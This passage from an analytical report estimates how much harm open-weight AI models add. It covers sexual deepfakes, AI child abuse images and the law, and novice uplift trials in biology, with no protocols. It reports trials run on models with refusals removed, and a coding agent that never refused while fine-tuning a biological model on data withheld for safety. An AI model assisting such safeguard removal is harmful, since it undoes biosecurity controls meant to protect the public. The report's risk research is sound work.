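There is more disagreement about images that show no real child. The philosophers Moen and Sterri argued in 2018, before today's image generators, that making and using such material may not be harmful in itself, and that it might prevent some offences by giving people another outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that, in practice, the images are often still connected to real children. Users can tailor them to a particular child, and LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned web images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, contained links to real abuse material. They also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, where a clinic controls the dose, because people use these images alone and without limit. They leave room for research into carefully controlled material for people trying not to offend, provided it draws on no real child.

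Whether such images lead people to abuse children is an open question. IWF cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children in which 37 per cent of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing CSAM. The survey had no comparison group of similar people who had not viewed it, so it cannot show whether viewing led to the contact or the same sexual interest led to both. Some studies of whole populations instead link easier access to pornography with fewer sexual offences, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that these were natural experiments and are difficult to interpret. Neither the survey, which covered CSAM in general, nor the population studies provide direct evidence about AI-generated images.

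#### The American ruling

A federal appeals court had to deal with this gap in August 2026. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The case concerns a software engineer accused of running Stable Diffusion on a laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children and of sending some to a minor. Prosecutors conceded that no image showed an actual child. The trial court had dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home, and the government appealed.

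The court had to fit the case between three Supreme Court decisions:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets states punish home possession of abuse images of real children, in order to protect those children and shrink the market.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on "virtual" images that involve no real child, because that ban also covered images that were not obscene.

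The government argued that obscene virtual images help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real abuse images, and make it harder to prove that a photograph is real. Each of these harms depends on someone taking further action. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, finding only a "remote connection" between such images and actual abuse, though it left room for evidence of a more direct link. The appeals judges found that the government had brought no such evidence, and their own review of the research was inconclusive. They held that the defendant could not be prosecuted for possessing the images at home.

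Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for new guidance because AI images have become hard to tell from photographs. The ruling is also narrow. It leaves the charges of producing and distributing the images in place, and it does not protect fakes of real children, which the 2002 decision described as closer to actual abuse images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court upheld the use of the same federal law against a man who had received obscene drawings of fictional children. The US Department of Justice (2026) reported that a jury in Springfield convicted a man in June 2026 in a case that included using an AI website to produce obscene images. An American can therefore face prison for making an image that he has a constitutional right to keep in at least one part of the country.

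#### The British position

British law covers far more private conduct than American law. Making, possessing and distributing AI-generated abuse images of children are all crimes, whether or not the child exists, and the law also covers cartoons and drawings. The UK government says such images can harm real children, citing fakes of known children, grooming and blackmail, and the normalising of abuse. American courts have found much the same harms too remote to justify punishing possession at home.

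For sexual deepfakes of adults, the focus of the law has moved from sharing them to creating them. In July 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended making it a crime to share them without consent. The offence in force since February 2026 covers creating or requesting one, even if nobody shares it, as PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) explains. Parliament passed the offence in 2025, but ministers brought it into force only after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised edits of real people's photographs, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). Another provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, criminalises making or supplying tools for producing such fakes.

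Other countries have moved the same way. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) put abuse images of children in their own category, partly because they were the only fakes that any country punished people for privately storing or viewing. South Korea has since made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes of anyone, after a wave of fake nudes in its schools and universities in 2024. These laws are evidence of what lawmakers regard as wrong, but they don't measure harm.

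In explaining why open image models added so much misuse, it matters little whether harm begins when an image is created or when it is shared. Sharing a file takes a second and hardly ever fails, so s is close to 1 on either view. Whether the child is real matters more. If the child is invented, the harm depends on what viewers, offenders or investigators do next, so the claim that the output is the harm is much weaker. IWF's totals include images of both real and invented children, because the legal test is whether the picture looks like a photograph, not whether the child exists.

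When harm begins also affects how to measure it. If creating a fake is already an injury, the total must include files that never leave their maker's computer, which hotlines cannot count.

### Why image misuse is easier to see

Once somebody shares an abusive image, though, it is fairly easy to count. The file survives, a trained analyst can usually tell from the picture that it is illegal, and organisations already exist to collect such files. The American prosecution came about after Meta found suspicious images in a private Instagram message in October 2023 and reported them to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The messages also mentioned Stable Diffusion. The opinion that Law.co reproduces mentions no earlier report of the defendant, although prosecutors say he had made hundreds of images on his own laptop, which were exposed when he shared a few.

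A scam email written by a model looks like any other email, and most recipients delete it. No hotline collects such messages, and an investigator who has one usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The best evidence of text misuse is therefore the provider's log of what users asked for. Developers of open-weight models have no such log by default, and Kapoor and colleagues note that this is true even when people run the models on rented cloud machines or through a hosting company. A hosting company knows which models its customers run, so it could help with monitoring, but a model run at home has no hosting company.

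Abusive images are easier to find than to trace to a model. Companies labelled few of the AI-generated files they sent to NCMEC as AI-generated. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a company may hold back from labelling a picture in case it shows a real child in danger.

Text misuse can also end up in the image figures. IWF's analysts found dark-web users discussing how closed chatbots had helped them set up open image tools. Any abusive images that followed would count as misuse of an image model, even though a text model had helped. The analysts know about the chatbots' role only because the users talked about it.

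When many steps separate an output from the harm, people usually notice only the final injury, and by then there may be little evidence of what the model contributed. A bank can count the money its customers lose to fraud without knowing how much of it they lost to emails that an open model wrote. A lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence of how much open text models have added to scams, harassment and abusive role-play. The largest attacks are different, because people would notice an epidemic or a long power cut even if nobody could show that a model had helped cause it. So the absence of such disasters is some evidence that open models have not yet made them likely.

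## When harm still needs laboratory work

### What a text model cannot supply

The second proposed feature is a physical bottleneck: the materials, equipment and tacit knowledge that a text can describe but not supply. To get from a laboratory protocol to an epidemic, somebody has to work with living material in an equipped laboratory. A swindler, by contrast, can take most of the steps between a scam email and somebody's money at a desk.

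Materials and equipment cost money, and some suppliers check what their customers order. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge. In 2024 OpenAI gave the example of mass spectrometry, which identifies substances by weighing their molecules. The steps are easy to write down but much harder to perform correctly on real samples. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the largest trial on the subject, compares biology tests to a driver's manual, since memorizing the manual doesn't show how well someone drives.

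A text model can give instructions for laboratory work, but the user still needs the skill to carry them out. An image model produces the finished picture, so the user doesn't need to be able to draw.

Image users can also make up for a low success rate by trying again, because a bad picture wastes only a few seconds and they can see that it is bad. Retrying is much harder in a laboratory, where a failed experiment can take days and a beginner may have no idea what went wrong.

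### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, tested whether text models get beginners past this bottleneck. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields.

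The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. The first group, of 76 people, could use the internet, including YouTube and scientific papers, but the study's computers blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same internet access and could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These were closed models, running without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

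Each person worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, so they had to find a procedure, work out the equipment, and choose items from a list that included unnecessary ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

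Before the trial began, the team had settled on its main measure, which was finishing all three core tasks.

| Task | With models and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
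| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62 per cent of the others, and that difference was statistically significant. This comparison deserves some caution because it leaves out the people who gave up and is one of many the researchers made.

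The group with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that novices with language models succeed 1.42 times as often as novices without them on a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data also fit a reduction in success. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

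### When hardly anyone finishes

The trial was large enough for the results the researchers expected. They planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to finish. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected lower rates, 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were far below both sets of predictions.

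At those rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. That doubling would have raised the share who finished from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, which many people would consider important. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead.

Active Site explains the low rates by noting that a person's chance of finishing is the product of their chances on each task. If success on each task were independent of the others, the rates in the table would multiply to about 2 per cent with models and 1 per cent without. More people than that finished, probably because the same few capable people succeeded at several tasks. When four or five such people decide the result, it depends heavily on which group they happened to be in.

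The trial is much stronger evidence against a large effect. Forecasters expected 27 per cent of people with models to finish, which would have been about 21 of the 77, but only four did. Across the three core tasks, the pooled analysis estimates that the success rate with models was 1.32 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 per cent, that is a gain of about 2 percentage points, or 9 points at the upper end of the interval.

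Small gains on each step can multiply, though. Suppose a project has three steps and a model raises the chance of success on each from 20 to 28 per cent (invented figures). The chance of finishing rises from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent, which is nearly three times as high but adds only 1.4 successes per hundred attempts.

Forecasters don't expect laboratory uplift to carry over fully to real attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would be accompanied by a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is well outside the interval that Hong and colleagues found.

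The trial probably overstates how often novices would succeed by themselves, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. It therefore tested whether a model could help with planning and tacit knowledge, but not with obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

The trial may also understate what the models could do. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, argues in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, and METR evaluates AI models.) Forty per cent of participants with access to the models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But the trial's data give this explanation limited support, because participants who used the models more or uploaded more pictures were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

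### Why the same models did so well on paper

Models of the same generation made a large difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the computing tasks, each working only with models or only without them.

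Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with only the internet to just over 17 per cent with models, roughly three and a half times as high. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5 per cent with the internet and 28 per cent with models, while expert virologists without models scored 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison somewhat favours the novices.

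The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they measured different things. In the formula for outputs that need further steps, the uplift is the gain in the chance of a usable output multiplied by the chance that all later steps succeed. Zhang and colleagues measured only the first factor, because their task ended with a correct answer. Hong and colleagues measured both factors together, including the work by hand.

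The internet also served people without a model better in the laboratory trial than on the test questions. Common laboratory techniques are well covered online, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The test questions were much harder to look up. Zhang and colleagues found one exception, a virology design task in which they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices without models scored 58 per cent and those with models 53, which is no real difference. That result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer, but it suggests that some of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right source.

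Novices also struggle to spot a model's mistakes. In the laboratory trial, participants using models to assemble DNA often received wrong sequences and wrong recommendations for materials. They submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the right materials no more often. In the computer study, a novice could do well simply by copying the model, whereas laboratory participants had to do the work themselves. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent working alone, while novices using models scored 25 per cent.

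Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that AI systems have passed the scores of human experts on most public biology benchmarks, after mostly trailing them in early 2023. Written tests alone are therefore no longer very informative. A low score used to be good evidence that a model could not help much, but a high score doesn't show that a novice could do the experiment.

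The first well-known uplift studies, in 2024, also stopped at planning. RAND, an American research institute, had 36 people draw up hypothetical attack plans with or without a model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With its model GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points out of ten higher on accuracy and the students 0.25 higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. These two studies did much to create the impression that text models add little in biology. That impression is out of date for work on paper, since Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with models about two years newer than GPT-4.

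*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier and much smaller laboratory test at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with OpenAI's model o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet group had succeeded. Scientists helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

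The Los Alamos team's observations are more useful than its score. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The newer model didn't make this mistake, but its answers took so long to read that they slowed volunteers down.

### Trained biologists

Novices may be the wrong people to test, because dangerous uplift could reach trained biologists first. The formula gives some reason to expect this, since trained biologists already have the laboratory skills and are more likely to turn better instructions into results. Highly specialised experts may gain little because they already know what the model would tell them. The largest gains could go to people who are competent in a laboratory but work in a different field.

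In spring 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence, and reported the results in the safety document for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In this paper exercise, they had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The trial used a version of the model without its built-in refusals.

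| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average fatal mistakes (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model (separate trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6, also older | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two fatal mistakes. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete its 16 hours while the others had three, so the apparent decline between the two older models may mean nothing. Anthropic also says that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because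 the procedure is difficult even for experts.

Newer tests, published in September 2026, suggest larger gains for biologists working outside their specialism. Anthropic had five teams use Claude Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team had biology expertise and a member skilled at using AI. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, while the other three had general microbiologists instead. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

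Specialist knowledge still mattered for catching errors. Reviewers of the same model found tenfold errors and guessed doses. People who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while the others carried them into later steps. Biology experts who explored harmful scenarios with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

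Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. The laboratory trial alone would suggest less concern. Anthropic relied on expert ratings and computer tests of a model more than a year newer, and nobody has checked that conclusion in a laboratory.

Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of a higher threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination* (CB stands for chemical and biological), agrees that it probably does. But the review objects that the judgement depends on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

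These results don't come from laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how much models improve trained biologists' work in the lab, and METR warns that such a trial would be substantially harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

### Agents that run biological software

Biological design tools are programs that predict how a protein or a stretch of DNA will behave, or propose new ones. Many are AI models trained on biological data. Researchers used to treat them as a separate risk from chatbots because only experts could get useful results from them. An AI agent might remove that requirement by reading the documentation and running the software itself.

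The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven closed and open-weight models. When asked which tool performs a given function, many scored around 80 per cent. All did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate two design tools, but few did so reliably, and many failures came from mishandled data. The closed models often refused when a task involved viruses.

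Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and did not check whether the proteins the agents designed would function. Their study covers only the first stage of a long process, since someone would still have to sort through the designs, make them and test them. But better software could also shorten the laboratory work, for example by producing a working design in five attempts instead of five hundred.

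Coding agents can also weaken the safeguards on biological models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) describes a test on an open-weight biological model whose developers had kept certain data out of its training for safety. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to fine-tune the model on the kind of data they had left out. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The model clearly improved on the data it was fine-tuned on, but its improvement on a small set of new examples was smaller and not statistically significant.

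This qualifies the idea that the effects of filtering training data survive fine-tuning. They may survive when the missing material is hard to find, but here it was public. Righetti and colleagues still think their altered model poses little danger at present, because other public models already do better at the relevant tasks.

They suspect that data, more than programming, limits what these tools can do. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million, while the decades of laboratory work behind its training data cost about $12 billion. That would make laboratory work a bottleneck in building the software as well as in using its output. They acknowledge that some harmful uses might need much less data.

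Automation could eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill. Béchard, in *Scientific American*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding a laboratory with 97 robots, due to operate by 2030. Someone who could send experiments there would need far less tacit knowledge. However, the operator could inspect each request and refuse it, much as a closed image service can. Righetti and colleagues favour controls at this point, such as oversight of remote laboratories and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, because an agent will find them harder to bypass than a model's refusals.

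### From closed models to open ones

All the trials of novices used closed models. Hong and colleagues blocked every model from other companies, so their trial applies to the open-weight models of 2025 only by inference. That inference is fairly strong for ordinary users. The best closed models of the time did little to help novices complete the work even with their classifiers off, and there is no obvious reason why open models that were no more capable would have done better. On one biology test, OpenAI's open-weight model scored only about a point below the company's best closed one.

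The trial's evidence is weaker for someone who adapts an open model. The trial did not cover models fine-tuned on biological data or models with their refusals removed, and only open weights let anyone make such changes without the developer's knowledge. Its mid-2025 result also does not apply to later open models that match the closed models of 2026.

Laboratory trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, so METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each release in between. If a trial then finds a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. METR says this does not work for releases that nobody can roll back, including open weights. A laboratory trial of an open-weight model would have to finish before its release, and Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a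 year and cost $1.9 million.

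## How many people want to do it

The third proposed feature is the number of people who would attempt a harm if it took little effort, which is separate from how badly each of them wants to do it. Most people would not want to start an epidemic even if the laboratory work were easy. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted mass death badly enough to spend years preparing for it, but very few groups have ever wanted that. A great many teenagers put classmates' photographs into nudify apps, though each may be acting on a whim and might have given up if it took an evening's work.

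Open image models made the most difference to people who only mildly wanted to make fake images and had never bothered to learn Photoshop. The A in the added-harm formula is the number of attempts, so it also depends on how often each person tries. One person can make hundreds of fakes in a weekend, while a single attempt at a biological weapon can take months.

### Demand for sexual fakes

Web traffic is the broadest measure of this demand. Lakatos's *A Revealing Picture* (2023), a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, found that 34 providers of fake nudes drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. It also found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services and together had at least a million users. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that 181 sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month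 from December 2025 to March 2026.

These two figures don't show that demand grew by two-thirds, because the second count covers five times as many sites. The average per site fell from about 700,000 visitors to about 220,000. Both counts use Similarweb, which estimates traffic with a model and had no data for 21 of the 181 sites. The totals probably count someone who tries three sites as three visitors. Some of the 181 are face-swapping or clothes-changing tools that people also use for innocent purposes. But the count leaves out Telegram bots and anyone who runs a model at home.

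People can also visit a site without making a fake. But if only one visitor in a thousand made a sexual image of someone who had not agreed to it (a hypothetical share), that would still be 40,000 people a month.

Most visitors seem to have gone looking for these sites. The ten busiest had 161 million visits in three months. About 52 per cent were direct, which usually means that people typed the address or had saved it, and 25 per cent came from unpaid search results. Display advertising accounted for less than 3 per cent and social media for less than 4 per cent. The sites typically give away one to five images and then charge 10 to 50 cents each, so even someone with only a mild interest in making a fake can do it.

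The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also cites a much larger number from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found that people had downloaded nudify apps from Apple's and Google's stores more than 705 million times. A download doesn't show what the person did with the app, so this number is weaker evidence of demand than it may seem.

Some people skip these services and run adapted models themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Nearly all of these models were fine-tuned to reproduce a particular real person. Some of the people depicted were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a closer check of 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent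 depicted women.

It is unclear how many of those downloads were for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to leave such tags off. Some people surely wanted harmless pictures of a film star. The number of downloads is also not the number of people, since one collector can download hundreds of models.

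Only 2,804 people uploaded these models. About half of them uploaded just one, and one person uploaded 975. All the models together earned roughly $1,500 in tips, so tips can't have been much of an incentive. A few thousand people with some technical skill were enough to supply everyone else. Biologists can't share their laboratory skill this way, because other people can't download it.

### Who the police caught in South Korea

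South Korean police figures give some idea of who makes sexual fakes. In August 2024 the public learned of Telegram chat rooms where members shared fake sexual images of people they knew, and the police began a crackdown. From January to November that year, police arrested 573 people for sexual deepfakes, 463 of them teenagers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. Ninety-four were under 14.

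Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports 1,438 arrests for such crimes in the year to October 2025. The Korea Herald reports that 895 of those arrested were teenagers, or about 62 per cent, down from 81 per cent in the earlier period.

These arrest figures are a poor measure of how many fakes people made. In October 2024, South Korea amended its law to ban possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the maker meant to distribute them (Moon, 2025, *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*). The change added new kinds of offender to the total, and may have lowered the teenagers' share if many of the new suspects were adults who only watched. Reports to the police also rose from about two a day to seven once the crackdown intensified. Teenagers who target classmates may be easier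 to identify than adults who target strangers, so the arrests could overstate how many of the makers are teenagers.

The cases show that making and sharing fake pornography takes very little money, skill or planning. Moon describes a 15-year-old who made 590 fake pornographic videos of female celebrities and distributed them through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. Teenagers with a grudge or a crush are common in any country, and the police partly blamed how easy the editing tools had become to use. The reports don't name the tools, so it is unclear how many of these fakes came from open models.

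### Known attempts at biological attacks

Researchers who look for biological attacks by terrorists or criminals find very few. The University of Maryland's database of ideologically motivated events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material contains 593 events from 1990 to mid-2024, including plots that never became attacks (Binder 2025, *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*). Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 28 used a biological agent, which is fewer than one a year. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin, a poison made by a living thing. Toxins can kill, but they don't spread from person to person.

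Other counts differ in what they include, but all are small.

- *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019.
- *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of between 0.35 and 3.5 biological crimes and terrorist incidents a year, many of them hoaxes or threats.
- ATSU, an American health-sciences university, summarises a database by the researcher Seth Carus covering 1900 to 1998. It lists 25 non-state groups or individuals with a significant interest in biological agents, of whom eight obtained or developed them.

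Nudify sites have some 40 million visitors a month, while there is about one known biological attempt a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference in demand, because nudify tools are already easy to use and biological attacks are very difficult. Some would-be attackers must have chosen a gun or a bomb because a biological attack was too difficult. Binder notes that violent groups generally lack chemical or biological skills, and about 84 per cent of the attacks in the database used chemicals, which are often easier to get. So we can't tell from the record how many people would try if biological attacks were easy. The number is probably larger than one a year, but very unlikely to be in the millions.

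### Comparing a common harm with a rare one

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Sexual fakes | Rare attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 50% | 0.2% |
| Extra successes a year | 490,000 | 0.02 |

The image model adds 490,000 successes a year, and the text model adds 0.02, or one every 50 years. Each successful attack would have to be 24.5 million times as bad as each fake for the two models to do equal harm.

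A pandemic could do as much harm as the fakes. If one death is judged to be as bad as 1,000 fakes, the totals match when a successful attack kills 24,500 people, and some pandemics have killed millions. That threshold would be lower if a death is judged worse than that, or higher if fakes are judged more harmful.

The invented 1 per cent is also probably too low for fakes of adults, since older tools already worked fairly well. If people succeeded 40 per cent of the time without the new model, it would add only 100,000 fakes, and each attack would need to be 5 million times as bad.

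The attack column depends almost entirely on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. If the model doesn't raise the success rate, it adds no harm, however severe an attack would be. Checking this with a trial would be impractical, because researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 people in total.

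### What a lack of incidents rules out

Without a trial, the absence of attacks so far is only weak evidence that text models add little risk. In the invented example, 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of success with the model's help, would leave a 67 per cent chance of no successful attack in ten years. Without the model, that chance would be 82 per cent. Ten years without a successful attack are likely either way, so they barely help to distinguish a model that doubles the risk from one that does nothing.

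Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to say how much a run of zeros rules out. If something has not happened in n independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The rule comes from asking how large the chance p on each try could be before n failures in a row became surprising, where "surprising" means having a probability below 5 per cent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the limit is where

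**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

In the invented example, people make 20 attempts a year, or 200 in ten years. If all 200 fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, more than seven times the model users' chance in the example. Ruling out a chance as high as 0.2 per cent would take 1,500 failed attempts, or 75 years.

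The same rule applies to time without an attack. The Maryland database records no biological attacks, except those using toxins, in the roughly 12.5 years up to mid-2024. Dividing 3 by 12.5 gives 0.24, so the record is compatible with a true rate of up to about one attack every four years. Only about 15 months of that period came after Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. Those 15 months are compatible with a rate as high as 2.4 a year, three times the average for all biological attacks since 1990, toxins included. The record up to mid-2024 therefore could not have shown whether open text models had doubled the risk.

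By the same rule, a lack of incidents is strong evidence of a low success rate when many people have tried. If a million people had tried to make fake nudes with an open model and none had succeeded, the success rate would very likely be no higher than three in a million.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate, which could be far lower, or even zero. The rule also assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, while real attackers differ in skill and can learn from each other. The count must also be complete, but Binder's team used only public sources, so the database misses any plot that governments kept secret.

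### When easier tools bring in more people

One objection to the third feature is that easy tools create demand, so the large number of people who make sexual fakes is a result of the tools and can't also be a reason the tools did harm.

There is considerable evidence that A grows when a tool gets easier to use. Lakatos judged that open image models were the main driver of the growth in fake-nude services, because providers could now make realistic images cheaply and their customers no longer had to run a model themselves. Uploads to Civitai of models depicting real people also jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model that was better and cheaper to adapt than its predecessors. By December, 44 per cent of the small add-on models for Flux on Civitai were for depicting real people. IWF says that cheap fine-tuning is "significantly expanding the pool of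 potential perpetrators".

The fuller version of the formula allows for this by giving A one value without the model and another with it:

**added harm = (A1 × p1 − A0 × p0) × h**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people a year would try to make a fake with the old tools, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a million would try with the new model, each with a 50 per cent chance. The old tools would produce 1,000 fakes and the new model 500,000, an increase of 499,000. Of these, 49,000 come from people who would have tried anyway and now succeed more often, and 450,000 come from newcomers. Someone who used the short formula with the old number of attempts would count only the 49,000 and miss about nine-tenths of the harm.

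The objection is right that A isn't fixed, which is why the third feature is defined as the number of people who would try if it were easy. But making something easier adds users only if people already want to do it or can easily come to want it. Many of those who now make fakes probably already wanted to and found the old tools too much trouble. Others may have picked up the wish from classmates or advertising. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools that ran on Facebook and Instagram in the UK between April and July 2025, and says that sites' promotional language often mentions "ex-girlfriends". In the online discussions it analysed, the motives were often power and public humiliation as well as sex. These wishes are common, and a better tool can bring them out or encourage them in many people.

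The number of attempts can also fall. In June 2026 South Korean police said that deepfake crimes had dropped from a year earlier, according to the Korean news report *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대* (장, 2026). The police credited tougher law and the certainty of punishment, but they have an interest in that explanation, and the report gives no figures for the drop. Still, people who only mildly want to make deepfakes are probably easier to deter than determined ones. Requests on X for the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women also fell sharply after xAI restricted the tool.

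Ease could also lead more people to attempt rare attacks, which changes the worked example a lot. Suppose the model doubles the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and also raises the number of attempts from 20 to 200 a year. The added successes rise from 0.02 to 0.38 a year. To match the total harm of the 499,000 added fakes, each successful attack would then have to be about 1.3 million times as bad as one fake, instead of about 25 million times.

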